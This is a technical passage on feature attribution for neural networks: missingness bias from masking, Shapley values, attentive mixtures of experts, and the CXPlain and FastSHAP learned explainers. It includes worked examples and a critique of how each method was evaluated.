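Masking part of an image can bias a network's predictions as well as remove information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs, the same size of block that CXPlain removes. If masking only removed information, the network's mistakes would be spread over many classes. Instead, as more patches were removed, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, since a photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions had little to do with what remained.

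They called this missingness bias and tested how it affects LIME. They computed LIME explanations of ResNet-50 using eight colours to replace removed regions, then compared the most important regions for every pair of colours. The explanations were almost as inconsistent as random ones. In a second test, they masked the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. Random explanations changed it about as often as LIME's did.

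LIME masks many regions at once, whereas the error-drop score masks a single block, about 0.5% of a photograph. The bias is probably smaller as a result for most networks, but it may not be negligible. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, report that ResNet50's probabilities were least reliable when only a small part of the image was masked.

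Their work also makes it possible to say exactly what the bias adds to the score. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Decker and colleagues proved a formula that splits a network's cross-entropy performance on any set of inputs into an information term, a calibration error and a constant. Subtracting the formula for all inputs but one from the formula for all inputs removes the constant and leaves

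average error drop = information lost + rise in calibration error.

The score is the sum of two terms. The first is how much less information the network's output carries about the label when the input is missing. The second is how much less reliable the network's probabilities become because the masked input is unfamiliar. Only the first resembles what Granger had in mind.

The second term can be large. With black as the stand-in, ResNet50's calibration error reached 0.418 at the worst level of masking. For comparison, an input that raises the probability of the right class from 0.6 to 0.9 has an error drop of 0.405. Blurring instead lowered ResNet50's worst error only to 0.416, but it lowered a vision transformer's from 0.262 to 0.037, so a stand-in that suits one network may be useless for another.

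### Networks that can handle gaps

One remedy is to train the network on images with gaps, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out. Masking then changed its predictions much less, and LIME explanations of them were clearly better than random ones. Vision transformers process patches as a set, so some patches can be left out entirely. When patches were removed this way, the transformer kept most of its predictions even after losing large parts of the image, and retraining made little difference.

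Jethani and colleagues train a separate network on randomly masked inputs, with a special marker replacing the missing values. If training succeeds perfectly, the network outputs the correct probabilities given whichever inputs are present. It can then replace the thousands of networks that refitting would need, and because the masking is random in training, it can't learn to infer the label from which inputs are missing.

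These remedies share LOCO's drawback, since a retrained network may work differently from the one already in use. The separate network has this drawback most strongly because, like refitting, it estimates what the data can predict.

Correcting the outputs of the existing network avoids most of this. Decker and colleagues divide the network's class scores by a constant that depends on the level of masking. This keeps the classes in the same order, and it reduced ResNet50's worst calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. To test the resulting attributions, they removed the highest-ranked features from several tabular datasets and retrained. On one electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% when the features were ranked with the correction and by 24% when they were ranked without it.

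Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fit a slightly more flexible correction. They begin with a classifier that finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour in view. Their method, MCal, multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with values chosen so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. They tested it on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, and measured the bias from masking as the shift in how often the model predicts each class. MCal often reduced this bias more than retraining did, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial.

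That conclusion may be a little strong. MCal applies the same correction to every input at a given level of masking, so it can fix a general tendency to predict "healthy" but not an unusual response to one particular missing input. A model can also predict each class at the normal rate and still be wrong about individual patients. Built-in support for missing values can make the bias worse. In the study, using this feature of XGBoost, a popular program that builds models from decision trees, increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets.

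Sridhar and colleagues also note earlier work in which a dishonest developer could exploit off-distribution inputs to hide a model's use of race or gender. The model discriminates on real applicants but not on the unusual inputs that explanation methods create, so the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination.

### OR and AND

Removing inputs one at a time causes a problem even with a perfect stand-in. Take a model with two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), where removing an input means switching it off. Both are on, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is the squared error.

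When both inputs are on and the model computes "x₁ OR x₂", removing either input leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on. Both error drops are zero, so the shares are undefined, even though removing both inputs would make the answer wrong. If the model instead computes "x₁ AND x₂", removing either input changes the output to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 1. Each input gets credit for a drop of 1, which adds up to 2, although the two inputs together reduce the loss by only 1.

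| Model | Error drops | Shares | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR x₂ | 0 and 0 | undefined | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A Shapley value averages an input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched on, starting with both off. In the OR model, the first input switched on reduces the loss from 1 to 0 and the second adds nothing. In the AND model, the loss falls from 1 to 0 only when the second is switched on. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5 in both models. The credit now adds up to 1, the total reduction in loss.

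But the Shapley values are the same for OR and AND, even though only OR keeps working if one input fails. The raw error drops differ: they are 0 and 0 for OR, and 1 and 1 for AND. The stand-in matters here as well. If we replace a missing input with a fair coin toss and measure the average output instead of the loss, each input's Shapley value is 0.125 for OR and 0.375 for AND.

A reviewer of Schwab and Karlen complained that masking inputs one by one treats their contributions as additive. This fails when inputs are redundant, as in an OR function, where removing either of two active inputs leaves the output unchanged. The ImageNet result, in which a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy, suggests that photographs are also highly redundant. A network may rely on a dog's fur and still lose almost no accuracy when we cover any one block of it.

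For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n × C(n − 1, |T|)),

where T runs over every set of the other inputs, v(T) is the reduction in loss when only the inputs in T are present, |T| is the number of inputs in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets. For a photograph with 196 blocks that is about 10⁵⁹ runs, so SHAP software uses a sample of the sets. Averaging over random draws instead of using one stand-in multiplies the cost again.

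Shapley values also make the off-distribution problem worse. The formula gives each set size the same total weight, so on average about half of the blocks are missing, and ResNet-50's predictions had little to do with the photograph once a quarter of them were missing. Masking every pair of blocks as well as every single block is a compromise. It takes 19,110 extra runs per photograph and keeps at least 194 of the 196 blocks in place. It would reveal the redundancy in the OR model and the duplicated barometer reading, but not in an input with three copies.

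## Attentive mixtures of experts: building the score into the model

Refitting a network without an input tests whether that input improves the prediction, as Granger's definition requires, but training a whole new network for every missing input soon takes too much computation. In 2018, Schwab and colleagues designed a network that needs far less, called an attentive mixture of experts (AME). It keeps the inputs separate until the last step, so they only had to train a small add-on without each one. The network outputs its attributions along with its prediction.

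### One expert for each input

An AME gives each input xᵢ, or each group of related inputs, its own small network, the expert Eᵢ. The expert produces a hidden state hᵢ, which is a list of numbers summarising the input, and a contribution cᵢ to the answer. Another small network, the gate Gᵢ, receives the hidden states and contributions of all the experts and computes a score sᵢ. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the contributions:

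aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ

The weight aᵢ is the attribution for input i. If two experts contribute 2 and 0.5 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the output is 1.7 and the first input gets 80% of the credit.

Language networks already used attention, a weighted sum of the same kind over the words of a text, and people often took the weights as explanations. One problem is that in a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, the state at each word already carries information from other words before it is weighted. A large weight on "film" may therefore be due to "terrible" just before it. In an AME, by contrast, cᵢ can depend only on xᵢ.

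*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) provides evidence that this separation helps. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, it was about 0.3 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When the network encoded each word separately, the correlation was higher by about 0.375 on average across the datasets.

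Separate experts stop information from leaking between their contributions, but it can still leak through the gates, because every gate receives every hidden state. Schwab and colleagues' argument that separate experts prevent leakage entirely therefore holds only for the contributions. Suppose expert 1 always outputs 0 and expert 2 always outputs 1. The model's output is then a₂, the attention weight on expert 2, which the gates can calculate from input 1 alone. If the output is 0.9, input 2 gets 90% of the credit for a prediction that didn't use it.

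This example is extreme, but some leakage is built into the design. Each expert handles one input, so information that depends on a combination of inputs, such as the shape of a digit, can reach the output only through the gates. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a similar leak in L2X, a method that trains one network to select the important inputs and another to predict from the selection. L2X still recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy when it selected only one pixel per image, because the first network encoded the digit in its choice of pixel.

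### Why attention weights need not track importance

A weight also doesn't reflect the size of what it multiplies. Suppose the weights are still 0.8 and 0.2 but the contributions are 0.1 and 2. The two terms are then 0.08 and 0.4, so the first input has 80% of the weight but supplies only a sixth of the output. In language models, each term is a list of numbers with a direction as well as a size, and terms can cancel each other out. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) therefore multiplies each weight by the term's relative size and by how closely its direction matches that of the total. In tests on four language models that removed highly ranked words, this measure identified the important words best and raw attention weights did worst.

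Removing the word with the largest weight may not change the decision either. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight in a text classifier to zero and rescaled the others. On each of four datasets, the decision stayed the same for at least 84% of the documents, even though these networks usually spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. Redundancy, as in the OR model, is probably part of the reason, since several sentences can each be enough to show that a question is about sport.

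*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace, accepted the weak correlations but showed that attention weights still carry useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a recurrent network trained to detect diabetes from hospital notes and imposed them on a simpler network that processed each word alone. The simpler network's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. They also found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on some of the datasets in the dispute, so those datasets provide little evidence for either side.

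Many current language models also contain mixtures of experts, but their experts all receive the same information. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, switched off single experts in three such models and measured the rise in loss, which is an error-drop score for experts. At each of five layers per model, they compared the active expert with the largest gate weight to the one with the smallest. The rise in loss differed reliably between the two at only one layer of one model, so gate weights that had not been trained to reflect error drops mostly did not reflect them.

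Training can even make the weights less accurate measures of importance. When the output changes by aᵢ for each unit of cᵢ, an expert with a weight of 0.01 receives a hundredth of the training signal it would receive with a weight of 1. It therefore improves slowly, so training does little to raise its weight, and a small early lead can grow until one expert has nearly all the weight.

Schwab and colleagues saw such a collapse when they trained an AME to distinguish five types of cancer by the activity of 100 genes. For each type, the gates put a weight of 1 on a different gene and 0 on the other 99. To do this, the gates must already have classified the cancer, much as in L2X.

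### Training the weights on error drops

The remedy is to train the gates to match error drops. It adds some small networks, the auxiliary predictors, which train together with the rest:

1. One auxiliary predictor receives the hidden states of all the experts and predicts the label. Its loss is ε(X).
2. For each input i, another receives all the hidden states except hᵢ. Its loss is ε(X∖i).
3. The difference between the two losses is the error drop for input i, and dividing by the sum of the drops gives a target share ωᵢ.
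4. A penalty measures how far the gate weights are from the target shares.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the n training examples:

L_MGE = (1/n) Σ_X Σᵢ ωᵢ ln(ωᵢ/aᵢ)

MGE stands for mean Granger-causal error. Take target shares of 0.775, 0.225 and 0. Gate weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.27, while nearly collapsed weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.52. The total loss combines the penalty with the ordinary prediction loss:

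L = (1 − α)L_main + αL_MGE

With α = 0 the network is a plain attention model. Schwab and colleagues mostly used values between 0.03 and 0.1.

These auxiliary predictors are closer to Granger's definition than masking is, because each one learns to predict without the missing input and never receives a stand-in. This works only because the experts are separate. No other expert receives xᵢ, so leaving out hᵢ removes all the information that came from xᵢ.

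The objective also gives credit to a feature that matters because it determines which other features to rely on, which plain attention can fail to do. Jethani and colleagues describe troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, whose level determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying. The gates of an AME could use troponin to shift weight between the scan and the X-ray while giving troponin itself almost none. But an auxiliary predictor without troponin could not tell which of the two to rely on and would make larger errors, so troponin would get a positive target share.

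Computing the targets requires the correct answer, which the gates do not receive. If the shares are valid probabilities, the gates minimise the penalty by outputting the average share over the answers possible given the inputs. This makes the score of a single prediction depend less on luck, such as whether the wind happened to match the forecast.

Duplicated inputs still get error drops of zero, as with any refitting method. When features help in combination, the definition works for AND but not for OR, although Schwab and colleagues say it "naturally resolves" such cases because both features get equal credit.

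A more basic problem is that the target shares describe the auxiliary predictors, not the part of the network that makes the prediction. Both parts use the same hidden states, so they may well depend on similar inputs, but the loss doesn't require it. Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, instead train attention through the main output. They run the network once with its learned attention weights and once with random ones, and train the difference between the two outputs to predict the label.

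### Digits and prescriptions

Schwab and colleagues first tested AMEs on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a network that distinguished 8s from 3s. In each of 100 images, they masked the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the prediction moved from 8 towards 3. The AME's weights did about as well as SHAP.

The comparison may have been unfair to SHAP and LIME, because the researchers took the absolute values of the two methods' scores. A pixel that makes an image look more like a 3 can then rank as high as one that makes it look more like an 8, and masking the pixel that favors the 3 works against the aim of the test.

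AMEs with a lower Granger-causal error also did better on the digits, and Schwab and colleagues take this as a sign that the error can indicate the quality of explanations. But they produced the two intermediate cases by stopping training after 10 epochs (passes through the data), so part of the pattern may come from comparing trained networks with partly trained ones.

The second test was to forecast next month's demand for prescription items in England, using data from 2011 and 2012. The 585 inputs formed six groups with one expert each: past demand, online searches, weather, demographics, the economy and the labour market. On practices not used in training, the correlation r² between the gate weights and the target shares was 0.84 with the objective and 0.19 without it. Plain attention therefore tracked the error drops poorly, and training with the objective brought the weights much closer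 to the target shares. This result doesn't show that the target shares were the right attributions, because the gates were trained to match them.

The clearest advantage was speed. These are the CPU seconds that each method needed to compute attributions, including DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods:

| Method | Digits | Prescriptions | Cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AME | 3 | 2 | 3 |
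| DeepLIFT | not tested | 24 | 6 |
| LIME | 2,063 | 10,464 | 80 |
| SHAP | 982 | 729,068 | 6,119 |

The longest SHAP run took over eight days of CPU time for 3 of the 1,891 test practices, with only five samples per explanation. The AME figures leave out training, but that took only about 0.2 CPU hours for the prescription data. The number of inputs is a bigger constraint, since each one needs an expert, a gate and an auxiliary predictor. In the notes to their code, Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen report acceptable performance on standard hardware with fewer than 200 experts, so larger images need a coarser map of importance.

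### The cost in accuracy

The AMEs predicted less accurately than ordinary networks:

| Model | Forecasting error | Gene-task error |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 32.79% | not tested |
| Plain feedforward network | 32.87% | 1.10% |
| AME without the objective | 33.08% | 4.86% |
| AME with the objective | 33.85% | 2.16% |
| ARIMA | 34.98% | not tested |

The forecasting error is a symmetric percentage error. ARIMA, a standard statistical method, used only past demand. The AME with the objective kept about half of the recurrent network's advantage over ARIMA. Schwab and colleagues suspect that the two parts of the loss pull the network's weights in conflicting directions. They recommend an α of about 0.03, which gave roughly 80% of the improvement in attributions and kept most of the accuracy.

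On the gene task, the objective more than halved the error of plain attention, presumably because it prevented the collapse. The model still made between three and four mistakes on the 161 test patients, compared with about two for the plain network, so the remaining gap is only a few patients even though it is large as a ratio.

### What a literature count can show

To judge the gene attributions, Schwab and colleagues took the ten genes with the highest average scores from each method and searched for publications linking them to the relevant cancers. They found support for all ten genes from the AME with the objective, eight each for SHAP and LIME, seven for DeepLIFT and two for plain attention. Plain attention gave weight to only five genes, so its score is two out of five.

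Support of this kind is easy to find. *Every gene can (and possibly will) be associated with cancer* (de Magalhães, 2022) reports that 87.7% of the human genes with at least one paper in PubMed also have a paper that mentions cancer. At that rate, ten of these genes picked at random would all have such a paper 27% of the time. Schwab and colleagues looked for links to particular cancers, which is a stricter test, but ten out of ten means little unless we know how many of the other 90 genes would have passed it. The difference between ten and eight could easily be due to chance.

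The classifier also had an easier task than finding the causes of cancer. It distinguished tumours of the breast, kidney, colon, lung and prostate. Even healthy kidney and colon tissue differ in which genes are active, so a gene may help the classifier only because it identifies the organ.

Even a perfect count would be little evidence of how the network works. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which fit what people expect, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. A literature count measures plausibility. If a network relies on an irrelevant gene, a faithful attribution will include that gene and lose a point. A list copied from a textbook would score ten for any network.

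A random forest, a completely different model that combines many decision trees, also scored ten out of ten, but its list shares only two genes with the AME's. When SHAP was used to explain the same AME, it agreed with the AME's own weights on only four of the ten genes. The count doesn't show whether SHAP or the weights describe the network better.

To test whether attributions are faithful, one has to change the network and check whether they predict the result. *CVTA* (2026) runs such a test on the forecasting model it introduces, which uses attention over several variables. Setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero clearly and consistently raised the error, so attention can pass such a test in some models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds the condition that the model must have trained on the altered states, since otherwise the result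 partly reflects unfamiliar inputs. In an AME, the auxiliary predictors meet this condition because each has trained without its missing expert. The main output has always trained with every expert, so switching one off would give it off-distribution inputs.

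## CXPlain: training a second network to predict the scores

An attentive mixture of experts can explain only its own predictions, so a hospital that already runs a conventional network would have to replace it to get attributions. Schwab and Karlen avoided this by training a separate network, the explainer, on examples of the existing model's error-drop shares. The explainer then predicts the shares for new inputs in a single pass. The existing model stays unchanged and only has to accept inputs and return outputs.

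CXPlain has no auxiliary predictors trained with one input left out, so it goes back to masking inputs. The drawback is that its scores again depend on the target model's output for inputs unlike its training data.

### From scores to a training set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each example into p groups of inputs. Photographs have the same 196 blocks as before. Schwab and Karlen cut digit images of 28 × 28 pixels into blocks of 2 × 2, which also gives 196.
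2. Run the target model on each of the N training examples, once with the example complete and once with each block masked. This takes N(p + 1) runs.
3. Compare the outputs with the correct answers and convert the error drops into shares, ω₁ to ωₚ.
4. Train the explainer to produce shares â₁ to âₚ from the complete example alone, by minimising the average over all examples of Σᵢ ωᵢ ln(ωᵢ/âᵢ).

The last formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that was also used to train the AME's gates. The target model is not used after step 3, so if the hospital later updates it, the explainer's scores will still reflect the old version until someone retrains the explainer.

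A reviewer of Schwab and Karlen's paper asked why they had not used the Euclidean distance between the two sets of shares. The Kullback–Leibler divergence suits shares that form a probability distribution, but shares can be negative when an input makes the prediction worse. The squared Euclidean distance has the same ideal solution, the average share among examples the explainer can't distinguish. With an output layer that allowed negative numbers, it could also have handled negative shares.

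In principle, the explainer can be any supervised model that can train on this objective. Schwab and Karlen tried two kinds of neural network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, and treats an image as a list of numbers, ignoring which pixels are neighbours. They suggest it as the default when nothing is known about the structure of the data. A U-net is a convolutional network that other researchers designed for segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to. It shrinks the image in stages to detect larger patterns, then enlarges the result in stages to produce a map. Schwab and Karlen reasoned that an explanation is also a map, with an importance score instead of a label at each location.

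These are the explainers they settled on, with training times on a desktop computer with one graphics card:

| Data | Target model | Explainer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 8 and 3 | ResNet-20 | MLP, two hidden layers of 126 units | 289 s |
| Digits 8 and 3 | ResNet-20 | U-net, 77 filters in the first layer | 499 s |
| Gorillas and zebras | ResNet-32 | U-net, 12 filters in the first layer | 372 s |
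| Short text messages | Random forest of 64 trees | MLP, one hidden layer of 162 units | 126 s |

The last row shows that the method requires little of the target model. A random forest has no gradients, so gradient methods cannot explain it. This forest received only word counts, while its explainer received the words in order, so the two models can take the data in different forms.

### The number of runs

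The training times don't include step 2, which can take longer than the training itself. The gorilla and zebra photographs came from ImageNet, and 60% of them went into the training set. If we assume 1,300 photographs of each animal, which is typical for an ImageNet class, N is 1,560 and computing the target shares takes 1,560 × 197 = 307,320 runs. Masking single pixels instead of blocks would have taken about 78 million runs.

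LIME and SHAP used 10,000 altered copies of each photograph in the same experiments. Preparing the target shares for CXPlain therefore takes about as many runs as explaining 31 photographs with either method. Once the explainer is trained, each new explanation takes one pass through it and none through the target model. Schwab and Karlen acknowledge the need for training as a limitation, but say that this one-off computation "typically amortises quickly".

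The saving is smaller compared with calculating the exact error-drop score, which takes 197 runs for each new photograph if the correct answer is known. The 307,320 training runs would be enough to calculate exact scores for 1,560 new photographs, so the explainer reduces the total number of runs only once it has explained more new examples than it trained on. This holds for any number of blocks, because training and exact scoring both take p + 1 runs per example.

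### Is the explainer necessary?

An explainer is useful mainly because computing the exact score requires the correct answer, which is missing when a model is in use. A clinic that wants to show doctors an importance map beside each X-ray prediction does not yet know whether the patient has pneumonia. The explainer needs labels only during training. Schwab and Karlen say that when labels are readily available, as during model development, the exact shares can serve as the explanation and no explainer is needed.

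Two reviewers doubted that the second network was worth having. One asked why anybody needed to do more after calculating the exact shares. The question came partly from a misunderstanding, because the reviewer thought the shares described the whole dataset. When Schwab and Karlen explained that each example has its own shares, the reviewer raised the score from 4 to 5, but still wanted a clearer account of the method and its goal.

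The other reviewer thought people would mostly use explanations to investigate failures. Failures are rare, so a slow method would be good enough. The explainer would also have to match the target model on exactly those examples, which is hard to guarantee.

This reviewer can explain 50 failures exactly with 9,850 runs, about 3% of the runs needed to prepare the explainer. Anyone who knows that a prediction was wrong usually knows the right answer too, and so can compute the exact score. The explainer is also trained on few failures. The digit classifier was right on 99.85% of test images, and at that rate 10,000 training images would include only 15 mistakes.

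The meta-review of Schwab and Karlen's paper called it a solid addition to the literature and said the reviewers found the response compelling. The explainer is easier to justify in routine use, where people want an explanation of every prediction as it is made, though even there it cannot recover the information the label would have provided.

Suppose that a classifier with two inputs gives class A a probability of 0.9 and class B 0.1. Masking input 1 lowers the probability of A to 0.6, and masking input 2 lowers it to 0.8. The exact scores depend on which class is correct:

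| Correct class | Error drops | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.405 and 0.118 | 0.775 and 0.225 |
| B | −1.386 and −0.693 | 0.667 and 0.333 |

If the answer is B, both inputs increased the model's error, yet both shares are positive because each is a negative number divided by another negative number. The explainer cannot determine which row applies. If A is correct for 90% of such examples, its best output is the weighted average, 0.764 and 0.236. A doctor would see the same map whether the inputs had reduced the model's error or increased it, although the label was used to measure that difference.

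We can also score inputs without labels or a second network by averaging each error drop over the possible answers, weighted by the target model's own probabilities. Input 1 then scores 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226, and input 2 scores 0.037. With cross-entropy, this average equals the label-free Kullback–Leibler score that was 1.46 for the dog-and-fox patch, and it takes p + 1 runs. If the target model is overconfident, the explainer has an advantage because the explainer was trained on the real answers. But if the model's probabilities are reliable, the missing label is a weak reason to train an explainer, and speed is a better one.

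### Intervals from many explainers

An explainer can predict the shares badly, so Schwab and Karlen attach an interval to each attribution. They use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling existing data. They draw N examples at random from the N training examples, allowing repeats, which leaves out about 37% of the originals. They train an explainer on this sample and repeat the process until they have M explainers. For a new example, each input's attribution is the median of the M outputs. A 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of these outputs, and its width measures the attribution's uncertainty.

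If five explainers give a block shares of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.30, its attribution is the median, 0.15. With the usual interpolation between values, the interval runs from 0.104 to 0.272. An interval from so few explainers depends heavily on the two most extreme outputs. Schwab and Karlen tried ensembles of 5 to 100 explainers. All the explainers in an ensemble can use the same target shares, so a larger ensemble requires more training but no more runs of the target model. Training a hundred MLPs for the digits would take about eight hours at 289 seconds each.

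The median scores for each input may not add up to 1. Suppose three explainers divide the credit among three inputs as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, so they are no longer shares of a whole unless they are rescaled.

The width of the interval shows how much an attribution depends on the explainer's training examples and on randomness in training. A wide interval is a good reason to distrust the attribution, but a narrow one means only that the explainers agree, and they may all make the same mistake if, for example, their architecture is too simple.

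The interval also doesn't account for flaws in the error-drop score itself. A 3 looks roughly like an 8 without the strokes on the left, so the blank areas on the left are strong evidence for a 3. Background pixels in these images are normally zero, so masking a blank block with zeros gives it an error drop of exactly zero. A hundred explainers would probably all learn to give those blocks an attribution near zero, so the interval would be narrow even if the blocks decided the prediction. The interval also wouldn't widen if a different stand-in for the masked pixels produced quite different shares, because every explainer trains on scores from the same stand-in.

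One reviewer felt that the uncertainty estimates were separate from the paper's main contribution, and these estimates apply equally well to other learned explainers. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) studied explainers that predict Shapley values. In one example, a language model classified a pizza review as negative. A thorough calculation gave weight to the words "not amazing", but the explainer highlighted "Better than" instead.

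They find such cases by training the same explainer several times from different random seeds and measuring how much the attributions vary. Where the variation is large, they combine the explainer's output with a direct estimate from a sample of masked inputs. For the pizza review, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. They measure that error against the thorough Shapley calculation, so their method, like the bootstrap, does not test whether Shapley values are the right quantity to estimate. CXPlain could not use the same remedy on unlabelled examples, because estimating an error drop directly requires the correct answer. Estimating these Shapley values does not, because they describe the model's output.

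### How far the causal claim goes

The abstract of *CXPlain* presents explanation as a "causal learning task" in which the explainer estimates how far inputs cause another model's outputs. In their discussion of limitations, Schwab and Karlen make the narrower claim that the scores are causal only in that they measure how far an input "caused a marginal improvement" in the model's predictive performance, and that they imply nothing about causes in the real world. The narrower claim fits the formula better, because an input can change the output without improving the prediction.

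One reviewer, who admired Pearl's theory of causality, was disappointed to find well into the third section that Schwab and Karlen did not use it. The reviewer urged them to say as early as possible that they meant Granger causality. Even after their response, another reviewer worried that most readers would think the paper was about the effects of interventions and "get quite confused". The published version still does not mention Granger until its third section.

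*Causal Machine Learning*, a long survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), describes CXPlain's score as a "causal influence" and refers readers to a definition based on structural causal models. Its account of CXPlain does not mention Granger. Under that definition, one removes the arrow from one variable to another and measures how much the second variable's distribution changes. This is a sensible way to describe an input's effect on a network, but it compares two distributions of the output, whereas CXPlain compares two losses.

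The survey also gives an example of why the limits matter to someone affected by a model. A lender's model rejects an applicant and recommends a higher income. The applicant changes jobs to earn more, which resets their years of employment to zero, and the model rejects them again. A high CXPlain score for years of employment could have shown the applicant that the model relied on that input. But no such score could have shown that a new job would reset their years of employment, because masking one input leaves the others unchanged.

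## How CXPlain performed, and the learned explainers that followed

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain by masking the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how much the target model's confidence fell. CXPlain did well, but the test closely resembles the way CXPlain is trained. It ranked lower in a later comparison by other researchers.

### The digit and animal tests

Schwab and Karlen used two classifiers. One distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s with 99.85% accuracy on test images, and the other distinguished gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73% accuracy. For each explanation method and each of 100 test images, the researchers used the method to rank the pixels, masked the top 10% in a digit or the top 30% in a photograph, and ran the classifier again.

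They measured the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If masking lowers p from 0.99 to 0.60, the log-odds fall from 4.60 to 0.41, a change of 4.19. This scale magnifies small changes near certainty. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of 2.31, more than the 1.79 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

On the digits, CXPlain with a U-net did significantly better than CXPlain with an MLP and about as well as the strongest rival, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. On the photographs, it significantly outperformed LIME, the strongest rival there. The plain gradient did poorly in both tests, as did Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

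CXPlain produced explanations about as fast as the gradient methods and much faster than LIME and SHAP. This comparison excludes the time spent preparing the target shares and training the explainer.

Schwab and Karlen also thought that CXPlain's maps looked better. In one photograph, SHAP and LIME gave considerable weight to the wall behind a gorilla, while CXPlain concentrated on the gorilla and, to a lesser extent, a window frame. But a classifier can rely on the background, such as snow behind an animal, so a map that highlights what a person would expect doesn't necessarily show what the classifier used.

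### Does the test favour CXPlain?

One reviewer, in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), suspected that the performance measure was closer to CXPlain's training objective than to those of its rivals. The formulas support this. Let p be the probability of the correct class and p′ the probability after masking one block. CXPlain's error drop is ln p − ln p′, and the performance measure, the change in log-odds, is ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p′/(1 − p′)). Both increase as p′ decreases, so they rank the blocks of an image in the same order. The test differs from the training targets mainly in masking about 20 blocks of a digit, or 59 of a photograph, at once.

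LIME and SHAP also mask blocks, but they fit their scores to many combinations of missing blocks instead of starting from the complete image each time. CXPlain's good result was not guaranteed, because the blocks that matter most individually may not matter most together. However, part of the fall in confidence when 30% of a photograph is missing may be missingness bias, a reaction to the blank patches themselves.

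Having only two classes also hides a weakness of the error-drop score. The score ignores an input that changes one wrong answer into another, which can't happen when there is only one wrong answer. As in the earlier test of attentive mixtures of experts, the researchers took absolute values of all the scores, which puts methods with negative scores at a disadvantage.

The significance tests account for variation among the 100 images but not among explainers. Each CXPlain result came from one trained network, which Schwab and Karlen selected from five tuning runs. Retraining the network or choosing two other animals might have changed the ranking.

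### Interval width and rank error

To test the bootstrap intervals, Schwab and Karlen checked whether attributions with wider intervals were less accurate. They ranked the blocks of each digit by the change in log-odds from masking them, and again by the explainer's scores. A block that is third in the first ranking and tenth in the second has a rank error of 7. They correlated rank error with the width of the 90% interval for the most important 2.5% of pixels, about five blocks per image.

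With only five explainers, the correlation was significantly higher than with random widths, and with 100 it was significantly higher still. A wide interval is therefore a useful warning. However, the first ranking comes from masking blocks one at a time, so this test cannot detect a fault in that procedure.

Another reviewer asked why they had not compared the intervals with the exact shares, which they could have calculated because the test images had labels. That would have been a better test, because a correlation shows that wider intervals tend to go with larger errors, but not that a 90% interval contains the exact share 90% of the time.

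### FastSHAP: learning Shapley values without targets

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) also used a one-pass explainer but trained it to output Shapley values. They pointed out that CXPlain's procedure could in principle work for any attribution method, since it only needs a set of finished explanations to learn from. Producing such a set for Shapley values would take far too long.

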